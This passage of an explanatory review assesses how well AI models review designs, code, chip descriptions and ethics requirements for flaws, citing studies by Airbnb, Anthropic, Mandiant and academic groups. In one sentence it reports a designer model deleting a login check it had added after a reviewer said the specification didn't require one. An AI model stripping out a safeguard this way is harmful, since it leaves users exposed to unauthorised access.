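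This is better evidence than similarity to an expert's list that an AI reviewer can anticipate real flaws from a design. But the score is a form of recall, with no penalty for irrelevant threats. Adamov and colleagues treat any generated threat that fits a framework such as STRIDE as valid, even if the application has no corresponding flaw, because the number of possible threats is unlimited. This is reasonable in theory, but it lets a tool improve its score by producing a longer, vaguer list. The results don't show how much reading it took to find the useful items.

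The researchers tested their own tool on only two applications, and GPT-5 may have seen descriptions of both during training. They renamed the applications to reduce this risk, but a model could still recognise a familiar architecture. *ACSE-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for threat modelling of cloud systems, also raises the concern that many security tests may measure memory as much as understanding.

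### A panel that reviews specifications

A specification can also go to several AI reviewers at once. Contrast Security's *Too Many Cooks* describes a small test of a four-reviewer panel that examined trust, access control, architecture and data handling. The company, which sells security software, gave the panel six specifications before anyone had written code. Four contained deliberate design flaws and two were supposed to be secure.

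The panel flagged all four flawed specifications and also reported problems in the two controls. One control described a standard login system based on JSON Web Tokens, which are signed messages that a server uses to recognise a user, and it had a real weakness that its writers had missed. It required the server to sign tokens with a method called HS256, but didn't require the server to accept only that method when checking them. Each token includes the name of its signing method, so a server that relies on that name may accept a token that an attacker has forged with another method.

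The test shows that such a panel can find design flaws, but a vendor ran it on only six cases, so it gives no useful estimate of how often a panel would find them. A panel that caught only half of all flawed specifications would still catch four out of four about once in 16 attempts. The discovery in the control is impressive, but it left the test without a good measure of false alarms. The panel reported something in every specification, as would a reviewer that never approved anything. Contrast Security judged the reports on the controls to be correct. It does not say which models it used.

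### Reviewing assurance cases

An assurance case is a tree of claims. The top claim might be that an infusion pump is safe for patients. Narrower claims sit below it, along with the reasoning that connects them and evidence such as test results. The safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, so a reviewer can easily spend more effort on the presentation than on the argument.

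Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published assurance cases, including those for a pain-relief infusion pump and part of Baidu's self-driving software. The models checked whether the evidence supported the claims, whether the structure contained errors, whether the argument was complete and clear, and whether anything undermined it. They produced 960 reviews, using three prompts with five runs each.

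One of the researchers scored all the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for informativeness (how concretely a review explained its points), coherence (how free it was of invented statements) and usefulness (how much it would help). The table shows average scores with a prompt that set out the review steps and included a worked example, except the last column, which shows the overall score with a plain prompt.

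| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness | Overall | Overall, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.68 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.33 | 2.16 | 3.08 | 2.19 | 3.07 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 2.83 | 3.13 | 2.49 | 3.59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.50 | 2.48 | 3.61 | 2.53 | 3.32 |

The detailed prompt helped every model, but the reviews were still much better at explaining problems than at being useful. One reason was that the assurance cases referred to outside documents the models had not received, and the models often reported these references as flaws. The system's developers would know that the documents existed and would have to dismiss each of these findings.

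In the infusion pump case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly noticed that the claim about preventing overdoses had no supporting evidence. The case used the same label, G3, for this claim and for one about preventing underdoses, which did have evidence. Gemini confused the two and reported that neither had evidence. All four models also missed some claims that the documents marked as undeveloped, and they didn't reliably find every duplicated label. A simple conventional program could do these last two checks perfectly, so there is little reason to use a language model for them.

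The models also rated the quality of the assurance cases. Their average ratings were similar, but they agreed on individual ratings about as often as they would by chance (Fleiss' kappa between −0.16 and 0.15, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). If a company required a minimum rating for approval, the result could depend largely on which model it chose.

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that the models can assist experts but can't replace them, because people still have to remove invented problems, find missed ones and supply context. The errors make this convincing for the models they tested. But the study had no ground truth, so it couldn't measure precision or recall, and no human experts reviewed the same cases. All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Newer ones may well make fewer mistakes in reading the argument, but they would still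 have trouble when they aren't given the relevant evidence.

### Whether to review early

A programmer who follows a flawed specification will build the flaw into the program. If the payslip service's specification lets anyone with a link open a document, correct code will do the same. A code reviewer may notice the danger, but a lasting fix has to change the specification too. In another test by Contrast Security, a designer model added a missing login check to its code, then deleted it after a reviewer objected that the specification didn't require one.

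A specification is easy to change before anyone has built anything from it. Contrast Security advises teams that can do only one review to review the specification. Its test doesn't support advice that strong, because it didn't compare how many flaws the same reviewers would catch in the specification and in the finished code. Code can also contain mistakes even when its design is sound.

The main objection is that AI reviewers can generate long lists of threats that nobody needs. Even a conventional STRIDE analysis can produce more threats than a team can handle, and a language model can add more with little effort. Verreydt and colleagues report that, in the biometric case, ChatGPT flagged repeated login attempts and recommended limiting them, which is standard advice for almost any login system. Another tool, STRIDE-GPT, listed an instruction to log all authentication attempts as a threat,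 although it is a countermeasure. In their view, a useful threat description identifies the design flaw and a fix, explains why the threat matters, and is specific to the system. Measures such as coverage of known flaws don't test for these qualities.

A long list might be tolerable for people with enough expertise to discard the bad items quickly. Another post on the Shostack + Friends Blog criticises a model-written threat model for relying on dated methods and calls it "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine". In the preliminary results of *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024), people with access to AI advice made more false-positive errors when checking threats.

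Another objection applies even to a perfect list. According to *How could LLMs change threat modeling*, much of the value of threat modeling comes from taking part, because people who work through a design together find better architectures and notice where the trust boundaries should be. Little of this appears in the final document. A team that receives a finished list may fix the items on it without learning to avoid similar flaws in the next design.

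This is a good reason not to replace a working threat modelling session with an AI report. It matters less where a team would otherwise do no threat modelling, as may often happen if one threat model takes 45 hours. The post favours a conversation in which the model asks awkward questions during development, and warns against letting it file threats automatically. A team could also do its own analysis first and then use an AI reviewer to look for omissions. That would keep most of the thinking with the people who know the system, and the VulnBank results suggest that a second pass can find flaws the first one missed.

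## Security review of code and chip designs

Recall is as hard to measure for code as it is for threat models, since nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a large program. In a study published in November 2026, Airbnb therefore tested AI reviewers on flaws it had already found and fixed in its own software.

### Airbnb's test on its own flaws

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri collected security flaws from a company's bug bounty program, the outside firms it hired for penetration testing, and its own security engineers. They kept only flaws that were fixed by changing the application's code. Each flaw must have been present just before its fix and absent just after, so the code's history provides the ground truth. Most benchmarks use invented or publicly listed flaws, which tend to be standard mistakes, whereas a company's own flaws often come from gaps in its access rules or misuse of its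 internal libraries.

In the pull-request task, the AI reviewer examined the change that had introduced the flaw, as it would have before the merge. An AI tool proposed the pull request that had likely introduced each flaw, and one researcher checked the proposals. The researchers dropped flaws that took several pull requests to create, which left 40 cases. In the repository task, the reviewer searched the code as it stood just before the fix. This didn't require knowing where the flaw came from, so this task could include more cases (49).

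The reviewer could read files, list directories and search for file names, but it couldn't run the code and wasn't told whether there was a flaw to find. GPT-5.5 then compared the reviewer's findings with the original report and judged whether a developer who acted on the findings would have largely fixed the flaw. The table shows each model's recall with Airbnb's normal prompts.

| Model | Recall, pull requests | 95% confidence interval | Recall, repository | 95% confidence interval |
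|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 37.5–67.1% | 61.2% | 47.2–73.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 20.1–48.0% | 71.4% | 57.6–82.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 8.7–32.0% | 36.7% | 24.7–50.7% |

With so few cases, the ranking of the models is mostly unreliable. Only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on pull requests is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also had a model study the missed flaws and rewrite the prompts. GPT-5.5's recall on pull requests rose to 57.5%, a rise well within the variation they would expect between runs, and the other two models did no better on that task.

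Even the best model missed nearly half the flaws at the point where a company would most like to catch them. Every flaw in the test had already got past whatever checks Airbnb applied when the code was merged. The test leaves out easier flaws that those checks stopped, so recall on an ordinary mix might be higher. But it also leaves out any flaws that nobody has found yet.

The repository task may be easier than it sounds. The model started from a list of modified files, and if these are the files that the later fix changed, it knew roughly where to look. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also kept only the cases in which an AI judge, given the description of the flaw, could detect it before the fix and not after. This would remove some of the flaws that models find hardest to recognise.

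### Why the models missed flaws

The researchers recorded which files the model opened and what it wrote in a trace of each run. On 12 of the 40 pull requests, Opus 4.7 reported no problems without opening a single file. Most of these were small changes, such as a one-line edit to a parameter or a new setting. Such changes can easily hide an authorisation flaw (one that lets people do things they shouldn't be allowed to), because the code that makes the change dangerous may be in another file.

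The repository prompt includes instructions to identify where outside data enters, follow it to dangerous operations and check the access control at every entry point. All three models opened, listed or searched files about two to three times as often on this task as on pull requests, and Opus 4.7's recall doubled. At least some of its failures on pull requests therefore probably happened because it didn't look through enough of the code.

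Sonnet 4.6 averaged 25 file operations per pull request, compared with 11 for GPT-5.5, but found fewer flaws. It sometimes noticed security-relevant code, saw a safeguard nearby and stopped without confirming that the safeguard covered that code. Suppose one function lets a user view a booking and another lets a user cancel it, but only the first checks whose booking it is. A reviewer that sees the first check and assumes the second function has one too will miss that users can cancel other people's bookings.

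Sonnet also noticed oddities without seeing how someone could exploit them. In one case, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 both examined code that bypassed a service's permission check. Sonnet described this as an unconventional way to write code, while GPT-5.5 concluded that anyone could trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user without logging in.

The internet company Cloudflare saw a similar difference when it tried several models on its own code. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview could combine several small bugs into one attack, then write and run code to prove that the attack worked. Other leading models would identify an interesting bug and describe why it mattered, but stop before showing whether an attacker could use it.

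In three of Airbnb's repository cases, GPT-5.5 read a file that used a common programming library in a well-known unsafe way, but reported nothing. This mistake can let an attacker run code on the server. Sonnet reliably found it.

The prompt may also have contributed to the misses. For pull requests, it instructs the model to miss a theoretical issue rather than generate noise, much as OpenAI's reviewer gives up some recall for precision. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet reported no security problems on 74% of the pull requests where they missed the flaw, and Opus reported none on 90% of those it missed. In some of these reviews, the model may have detected a possible flaw but left it out because it couldn't confirm it. A user couldn't distinguish these from reviews where the model detected nothing.

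### False alarms and the AI judge

Airbnb's study doesn't measure precision, and its ground truth couldn't be used to calculate it. In one repository case, the known flaw exposed private messages through one endpoint, an address at which a program accepts requests. Sonnet 4.6 missed that flaw but flagged missing permission checks on five related endpoints. All five could be real flaws that nobody had reported.

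*RealVuln* (2026) measures the recall and precision of scanners on real code. Kolega.Dev, a specialised AI scanner, had 81% recall and 39% precision, while two others had about 49% recall and 78% precision. Kolega.Dev ranked first because the benchmark uses the F3 score, which treats recall as three times as important as precision. If the two counted equally, Kolega.Dev would score about 52 out of 100 and the other two about 60. Which scanner suits a team better therefore depends on how much time the team loses to false alarms. The conventional rule-based scanners had lower F3 scores than every general-purpose language model.

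A high precision figure can also mislead. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8%. But those 1,900 were probably not a random sample, and may have been the most promising candidates. The severity ratings were less reliable. Of 27 flaws later listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, the model had overstated the severity of 13 and understated that of one. It rated eight as critical, but only one kept that rating.

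Airbnb's figures are also uncertain because GPT-5.5 judged the findings of all three models, including its own, which it may have favoured. It also returned "unknown" on seven of Sonnet's pull-request reviews, compared with one each for GPT-5.5 and Opus. If all seven reviews had identified the flaw, Sonnet's recall would have been 50%, close to GPT-5.5's 52.5%.

AI judges can be accurate at this kind of matching. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security checked a random sample of 50 findings without seeing the judge's decisions, and the judge agreed with them on 48. In the other two cases, it rejected a valid match. This result supports the method in general, but it doesn't rule out bias when a model judges itself.

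### How much more newer models find

All three models in the Airbnb study now have successors. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow, often without crashing or otherwise obviously failing. Anthropic tested nine models on 21 known bugs in four open-source projects, giving them the source code without the fix. A bug counted as found if the model produced an input on which the faulty and fixed versions behaved differently.

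According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement came from memory. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten that had become public by the end of 2024. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

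The improvement is large even on the bugs that no model had memorized, so Airbnb's percentages probably understate what a company could get from the latest models. The two tests are not directly comparable, though, because Anthropic gave each model three attempts per bug and up to 1,000 inputs per attempt, while Airbnb ran each review once. Many logic bugs also have nothing to do with security.

### How well people do the same job

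Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, measured how often human reviewers find security flaws. They recruited 150 people online, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional software development experience, and asked each to review a code change containing two planted flaws. One flaw put sensitive information in an error message, and the other protected passwords with MD5, which attackers can break quickly.

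Of the 33 people who received no special instructions, one found the error-message flaw (3%) and seven found the MD5 flaw (21%). Of the 41 others who were told to look for security problems, 46% found the error-message flaw and 61% found the MD5 flaw. Across both flaws, recall was 12% without the instruction and 54% with it.

Two further groups also received a security checklist, but they did no better than the people who were simply told to look for security problems, even when every item on the checklist was relevant to the code under review. Lists of flaws seem to help AI models more. One possible reason is that many of the people who missed the MD5 flaw didn't know MD5 was weak, and a reminder to check the algorithm doesn't supply that knowledge.

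Some of the human errors resemble those in Airbnb's traces. One participant missed the MD5 flaw after assuming that another part of the software could configure the algorithm. Another had focused on the code's structure and readability. Three participants who had been given no security instructions thought such flaws were not their responsibility, and one of the three expected a separate security assessment to deal with them.

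Airbnb's AI reviewers had instructions to look for security flaws, so the fairer comparison is with the people who also had that instruction. Those people had a recall of 54%, close to GPT-5.5's 52.5% on pull requests, but the similarity means little because neither study tested people and AI models on the same code. Braz and colleagues planted two well-known flaws in a short code change, while Airbnb used flaws that had escaped notice in a large commercial system. People might find fewer of Airbnb's flaws, and the models might find more of the planted ones.

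The participants were also mostly software engineers, not security specialists, so their results don't show what an expert would find. But the 12% figure suggests that a company replacing ordinary code review with an AI security reviewer may be replacing a process that caught few security flaws.

### Flaws that depend on the whole system

Some flaws are hard to find because the code alone doesn't show what the system should do. In July 2026, Theori, a security company that sells a scanner called Xint, published *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, which reports the results of scanning 28 applications that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had written or rewritten. The models had built 27 small applications from scratch, and one model had rewritten a large content management system to make it more secure.

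The scans produced 434 findings after Theori removed duplicates and invalid reports. Injection flaws, in which an application treats an attacker's input as a command, were rare in the small applications. In Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, says that models understand well-documented flaws better and need less context to find and fix them. A single line of code is often enough to show the problem.

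Resource exhaustion was the most common problem, at 21% of all findings. For example, a program might let anyone request an unlimited number of records at once, so an attacker could overload the server or run up a large bill. To recognise this as a flaw, a reviewer needs to know how many requests the service should handle or how large an upload may be, which the code often doesn't specify.

Authorisation flaws made up 11% of the findings in the small applications and 28% in the large one. The small applications usually stopped one user from editing another's post, which takes a simple check in one place. The large system had more complicated permissions. For example, someone who managed one discussion board could edit a board they didn't manage. A rule that limits managers to their own boards has to hold across hundreds of endpoints, and a reviewer who reads one change at a time may never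 see the endpoint where the check is missing.

This test measures the security flaws that AI coding models leave in their programs, not how well AI reviewers catch them, and it includes only flaws that Theori's own scanner found. The comparison by size depends on one large application, which differed from the others in more than size. Theori is also inconsistent about how it confirmed the findings, saying in one place that it proved they were exploitable and in another that they are "not exploit-proven".

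Airbnb's traces provide more direct evidence about reviewers. All three models consistently missed resource exhaustion and errors in business logic, such as the rules for who may do what and when. They also missed flaws that can be recognized only by knowing which data the company treats as internal, and flaws where data passed through several services before doing harm. If coding models often leave resource exhaustion flaws and reviewing models tend to overlook them, an AI reviewer will help least with one of the most common problems.

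An AI reviewer may find many more logic bugs when it is told how the system should behave. In Anthropic's test of logic bugs, Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs when it had to work out the rules from the code, but 20 when the researchers supplied the rule that each bug broke. In ordinary use nobody knows in advance which rule the code breaks, so a company could not expect this much improvement. It could still give the reviewer written rules along with the code, such as its upload limits and who may edit what.

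The same lack of context helps explain why Mythos Preview's severity ratings were inflated. The model rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates other programs' tasks, as critical. The project's maintainers rated it low because an attacker would need to already have a privileged internal credential to exploit it.

### A flaw that went unnoticed for 21 years

An AI reviewer can have an advantage over people when the relevant facts are scattered through the code and its settings. Anthropic used Claude to examine 25 major open-source projects with more than five million lines of code. Claude listed over 17,000 configuration options, 3,842 of which affected security, and looked for combinations that weakened the software's protections.

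TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes an unsafe combination of two settings that had gone undetected for 21 years. One required anyone who connected to prove their identity with a certificate. The other was meant to delay that check but disabled it. The software accepted both without a warning, so an administrator could believe the check was active when it was not.

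People could easily miss this flaw because each setting looks reasonable by itself. The projects had an average of about 150 security-related options each, which makes more than 11,000 possible pairs per project. Checking them all is tedious, and few people would do it. The flaw's age therefore doesn't prove that human reviewers examined this combination and failed to see the problem, because perhaps nobody had looked.

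Anthropic's test of logic bugs also turned up 316 bugs that were not on its list, all in older versions of the four projects. The maintainers had already fixed or already knew about 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. An AI judge verified these bugs, so the count may include some mistakes.

### Mandiant's pipeline

Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (August 2026) describes how Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, uses a series of AI agents to analyze how a system works before looking for flaws in it.

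An agent first works out what the software is for, reads its documentation and marks directories to skip, such as those containing only tests. Other agents study particular areas, such as login and permissions, and another combines their results into a threat model. A Mandiant consultant must verify the threat model before the process continues.

Next, agents running a small, inexpensive Gemini model go through every remaining file and list the entry points where users can send data. Other agents collect the code relevant to each entry point, which may be spread over many files. In a payslip service, for example, an agent might start from the web address that returns a payslip and gather the code that checks the user's login, reads the payslip's number and fetches the document from the database.

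Two more kinds of agent then suggest possible flaws. One examines who can reach each entry point and what they can do there. The other follows user input through the program to see whether it reaches an operation where it could do harm. In the payslip service, the first might suggest that the program checks whether a user has logged in but not whether the payslip belongs to that user. At this stage the agents are supposed to produce many ideas with little checking, and a filter that the consultant configures keeps the number manageable.

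Several agents then assess each suspected flaw independently. Mandiant runs them at a high temperature, which makes their answers vary more, so that they consider a wider range of possibilities. A final agent weighs their verdicts and marks the suspected flaw as confirmed, disproven or rejected. A suspected flaw is rejected if it doesn't fit the threat model or isn't a security flaw.

A consultant then tries every attack that the agents have confirmed. For the payslip flaw, the consultant might log in as one employee and request another's payslip. If the attack fails, perhaps because a safeguard outside the code blocks it, the consultant discards the finding.

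During an investigation into stolen source code, the pipeline found more than 100 real critical vulnerabilities in two days. It has produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months, and 12 flaws in public software have received entries in the vulnerability catalogue. Mandiant doesn't report the pipeline's precision or recall, so it is unclear how many flaws it misses.

The human checks at the end remove false alarms, but the process doesn't include a check on the suspicions that the agents reject. This makes the consultant's approval of the threat model more important. If the threat model wrongly treats part of a program as accessible only to administrators, the agents could reject a real flaw there as irrelevant, and no consultant would see it. A directory that the first agent wrongly excludes would get no review.

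Mandiant tries to reduce missed flaws by giving the agents rules based on its consultants' experience with particular languages, frameworks and kinds of vulnerability. It tests the pipeline on programs it wrote with planted flaws, which consultants have confirmed are exploitable. It avoids public collections because a model may have memorised the answers, as some did in Anthropic's test. An AI grader compares the results with the list of planted flaws and counts only exact matches, not similar descriptions. A second agent checks whether findings that aren't on the list are real, and a human expert checks the grading.

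### Chip designs

Mistakes in a chip become much more expensive to correct as the design nears manufacture. *MARVEL* (Collini, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that examines the code describing a chip's circuits. A supervising agent based on GPT-4.1 reads the chip's documentation, decides which security properties the chip should have, and sends files to six specialist agents. Most of these can use conventional verification tools or search a database.

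| Specialist agent | How it looks for flaws |
|---|---|
| Linter | Picks relevant rules for a tool that detects suspicious patterns in code, then filters the tool's warnings |
| Assertion | Writes statements that should always be true of the circuit, which a formal verification tool tries to disprove |
| CWE | Compares the code with the description and examples of a known type of weakness |
| Similar bug | Searches for lines that resemble a line already known to be faulty |
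| Anomaly | Groups similar lines and examines those that fit no group |
| Simulator | Runs the chip's existing tests in simulation and studies the failures |

In one example, the supervisor asks about a controller that moves through a fixed set of states. The linter agent searches 1,255 rules for those that apply, then runs the tool, which reports that the controller can never reach one of its states. The agent explains the problem and gives the line number. The supervisor can accept the answer, read the file itself or ask another specialist.

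Collini and colleagues tested MARVEL on 12 parts of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, using a version in which the organisers of a hacking competition had planted realistic flaws. The system reported 48 problems, of which 20 were real, a precision of 41.7%. It gave the correct line of code for 11 of the 20 real flaws, the wrong line for five and no line for four. A run on one part of the chip took at most 23 minutes and cost no more than about $2. The researchers estimate that an experienced engineer would need several hours.

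They consider this precision good for security work, since a missed flaw can do so much damage later. That is reasonable if an engineer can dismiss a false report quickly. But the competition's organisers deliberately filled this chip with flaws, so the same system would probably produce a higher proportion of false alarms on a normal design.

Collini and colleagues don't report recall. MARVEL found no flaws in two of the 12 parts, and the results don't show whether it missed any there. The researchers used models from 2025 or earlier and generally chose the cheapest ones that gave satisfactory results, so MARVEL might do considerably better with current models.

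The conventional tools did not prevent the false alarms. The linter agent contributed to 11 of the reported problems, nine of which were false. The assertion agent often wrote statements that the verification tool could process but that did not test the intended security property.

MARVEL also missed at least one flaw that, according to Collini and colleagues, either its linter agent or its CWE agent could easily have caught. In one file, the designers had left a connection for securely erasing memory without a signal, and the supervisor never ran either agent on that file. Running the fast checks on every file automatically would avoid this kind of miss and leave the supervisor to decide which warnings matter and where to use the slower tools.

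## Ethics review of software and AI system designs

An ethics reviewer has to turn a principle such as fairness into something people can check, because it can't prove its findings with a working attack. Most research on such reviewers concerns software that uses AI and whose design is still a description or a list of requirements.

### From a principle to a test

The reviewer starts with a principle, then works out which people the system could affect and how it might harm them. It then writes an ethics requirement meant to prevent the harm and a pass-or-fail acceptance test for the finished system.

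*Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) uses two test cases, one of which is an app that translates Saudi Sign Language. The app films a person signing and sends the video to the cloud, where a model turns it into text. A researcher with three years' experience developing the system listed 13 ethics requirements for it. The table shortens four of these requirements and adds illustrative principles, harms and tests.

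| Principle | Affected group | Possible harm | Ethics requirement | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Women who sign while wearing a niqab | The app mistranslates them more often | Accuracy stays high for all users, including people with niqabs, gloves or face masks | Accuracy on new videos is at least 95% in each group |
| Privacy | People who sign in front of the camera | Their video leaves the device without their knowledge | The app tells the user that the video goes to the cloud | No upload starts until the notice has appeared |
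| Transparency | People who act on the translation | They treat a guess as certain | The app tells the user when its confidence is below 90% | Every low-confidence translation in a test set carries a warning |
| Consent | People filmed for the training data | The developer uses their faces without permission | Everyone filmed signs a consent form | An auditor finds a signed form for each person |

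The fairness test has to check each group separately. Suppose signers in niqabs appear in 5% of the test videos, and the app gets 75% of their sentences right and 97% of everyone else's. Its overall accuracy is about 96%, so it would pass a test that required only 95%. The test also needs enough videos. If the app translates 45 out of 50 correctly, its true accuracy could be from about 79% to 96%.

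A system can also pass the test without preventing the harm, because the requirement protects "the user", who may not be the person at risk. The sign-language system, for example, is meant for help desks as well as phones. If a clerk operates it, the clerk sees the privacy notice, but the Deaf person in front of the camera may not.

*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) uses an ethical matrix in which each row is a group of people, each column is a kind of flaw in an AI system, and each cell lists the harms that the flaw could cause that group. To fill in the cells, 251 students and ChatGPT-4 read short scenarios about medical diagnosis and hiring, then chose likely harms from a list. When a diagnostic system relied on a poor proxy for what it was meant to measure, 79% of the answers included stereotyping of the patients' social group. When a hospital used a system in a setting it wasn't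 designed for, stereotyping was again the most common answer, but only 42% of the answers included it.

Tantalaki and colleagues left out harms to society as a whole, because these are hard to trace to a particular design decision. Any review that demands a test for every requirement will tend to leave them out too. If hospitals dismiss their interpreters because of the translation app, Deaf patients may be worse off, but no test of the app would detect this.

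### MALEA

Yamani and colleagues built MALEA, a system of four AI agents that drafts ethics requirements from a short product description. All four agents run on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024.

A requirements engineer agent first writes at least five user stories about transparency, fairness and data. Each story is a short statement of what someone needs from the system, with acceptance criteria. A quality assurance agent checks that every story covers one thing, contains nothing superfluous, is clear and is specific enough for a team to estimate the work. The engineer agent then revises the draft in response.

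The draft then goes to the ethics advocate agent. Its role prompt describes it as "known for your commitment to spot ethical issues related to each stakeholder involved" and requires it to work through the values one at a time. The prompt also bans general phrases such as "all skin tones", so the acceptance criteria have to list the categories. The engineer revises again, and once the advocate approves the draft, a documentation assistant agent prints the final list without comment.

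The conversation ends when the quality agent has written "The requirements are approved from a quality point of view" and the ethics advocate has written the same about ethics. Otherwise, MALEA's control program stops the conversation after each critic has responded twice and returns the latest draft, even if the ethics advocate hasn't approved it. Yamani and colleagues set this limit of two refinement cycles because the critics could keep raising minor objections without agreeing, and the models tended to produce too many requirements.

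Yamani and colleagues compared MALEA with a single prompt that gave the same model the same values. The second test case was a web application that detects fake reviews written in Arabic. They interviewed one researcher for each system and used the resulting requirements as the ground truth.

| System and method | Requirements produced | Interview requirements covered | Recall | Precision | Relevant extras that only this method found |
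|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign language, single prompt | 24 | 8 of 13 | 61.5% | 50.0% | 1 |
| Sign language, MALEA | 28 | 7 of 13 | 53.8% | 42.9% | 12 |
| Fake reviews, single prompt | 21 | 6 of 8 | 75.0% | 42.9% | 4 |
| Fake reviews, MALEA | 25 | 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 72.0% | 4 |

In both cases, the methods differed by only one requirement, although the differences in recall look large. Across the two systems, each method covered 14 of the 21 interview requirements. The paper's conclusion gives MALEA an overall recall of 81%, against 75% for the single prompt, but this calculation counts a requirement more than once if several generated requirements match it. Each method ran only once per system, so another run could easily reverse the order.

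MALEA's advantage lies in the requirements it added. For the sign-language app, these included an incident response plan, an opt-out for users, limits on reusing users' data, and features for people with different cognitive and sensory abilities. For the fake-review detector, they included rules for keeping and deleting data.

MALEA also made vague requirements easier to test. Where the single prompt asked for encryption, MALEA named the encryption standards. It also specified that appeals from people whose genuine reviews the system had removed should get a response within 72 hours. A tester can check that deadline, but the model chose it without information about how many appeals there would be or what a delay would cost a seller. Elsewhere it left placeholders for people to fill in, such as a gap between groups of no more than "Z %". A placeholder seems better when the number depends on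 a value judgement, but the agents' prompts had no instructions on when to leave one and when to choose a figure.

Both methods missed the requirement that everyone filmed for the training data sign a consent form. This is one of the least controversial requirements in research ethics, and "data including privacy" was one of the themes in the prompts. They also missed the requirements for a log of mistranslations, a record of design trade-offs and a limit on response time.

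### What counts as a miss or a false alarm

The ground truth in this study was limited. The interviews lasted 30 and 35 minutes and covered only transparency, fairness and data, using 12 cards from ECCOLA, a deck designed to prompt discussion of AI ethics. The interviewees had one and three years' experience with their systems. A newer Gemini model then split the AI output into separate requirements, and the first author checked and corrected the result.

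A "false positive" here is any generated requirement that the interviewee hadn't mentioned. MALEA produced 16 for the sign-language app, but Yamani and colleagues considered at least 12 of them relevant. Counting those 12 as correct raises precision from 43% to 86%. The researchers considered a requirement for regular audits under an international security standard less relevant, because whether the app needs them depends on its contracts and the law. The other three also appeared in the single prompt's output, and the researchers didn't rate their relevance.

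It's also unclear how much a "miss" matters. The interviewee for the fake-review detector wanted it to ignore expressions that have different meanings in different Arabic dialects. Neither AI method suggested this, but it is one way to treat dialects fairly, and another expert might have preferred a different one. Users might consider the five-second limit on response time an ethical issue, even though it hardly sounds like one. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a large study of the risks that people report with chatbots, found that users complain most about basic performance failures, not the subtler ethical issues common in the technical literature.

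Adding more experts doesn't necessarily produce a better answer key. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), annotators judged that 93% of the risks written by a language model were correct, but agreement within each group of three annotators averaged only 25%, on a scale where 100% is perfect. A high share of findings judged correct may therefore be a poor guide to whether another expert would accept the same ones.

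A model can be tested by whether it disagrees with people more than they disagree with each other. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) made this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using reports of injuries from self-driving vehicles. Average agreement was 0.69 between the model and a person and 0.56 between two people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For incidents involving chatbots, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. Each topic had only three or four human raters. The harms had also already happened, which makes them easier to classify than harms that a design might cause. A reviewer can also match the average opinion while missing a harm that only one well-informed person would notice.

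### An ethicist on a team of programmers

MALEA stops at requirements. At Tampere University in Finland, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Agbese and colleagues tested a system that also writes the program (*Can We Trust AI Agents?*). Three agents based on GPT-4o mini, two playing senior Python developers and one an AI ethicist, take turns speaking for five rounds, and each sees the whole conversation so far. Every contribution must include a reply, a reflection, code and a critique.

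The three projects came from real incidents: an Amazon recruiting tool that ranked women lower, fake AI-generated news about Black celebrities, and software that labelled photos of Black people as gorillas. The agents had to design a fair recruitment tool, a system for detecting deepfakes and an image classifier without racial bias. They ran three times on each project and produced about 2,000 lines of discussion and code per run. A single request to GPT-4o produced about 80 lines and no code.

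GPT-4o then sorted the output into themes, which included bias detection, user consent, transparency and compliance with EU law. No person checked its analysis. The themes are also weak evidence that the ethicist contributed much, because some of them were already requirements in the project descriptions. The recruitment tool's description included instructions to eliminate gender bias and comply with the EU AI Act. The ethicist had no copy of the act. The descriptions didn't mention user consent or transparency, but the list of themes doesn't show whether the ethicist or a programmer raised them.

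Length is an even poorer measure, since three agents with five turns each will write more than one model that answers once. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues would have had to run the two programmers without the ethicist to isolate its effect. They tested only whether the code would run, not whether it worked or was fair. An "evaluate_bias" function may calculate something useless, or the rest of the program may ignore its result. The code was also scattered through the conversation, relied on an outdated package and in one case referred to a module the user would have had to supply.

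### People and GPT agents on household robots

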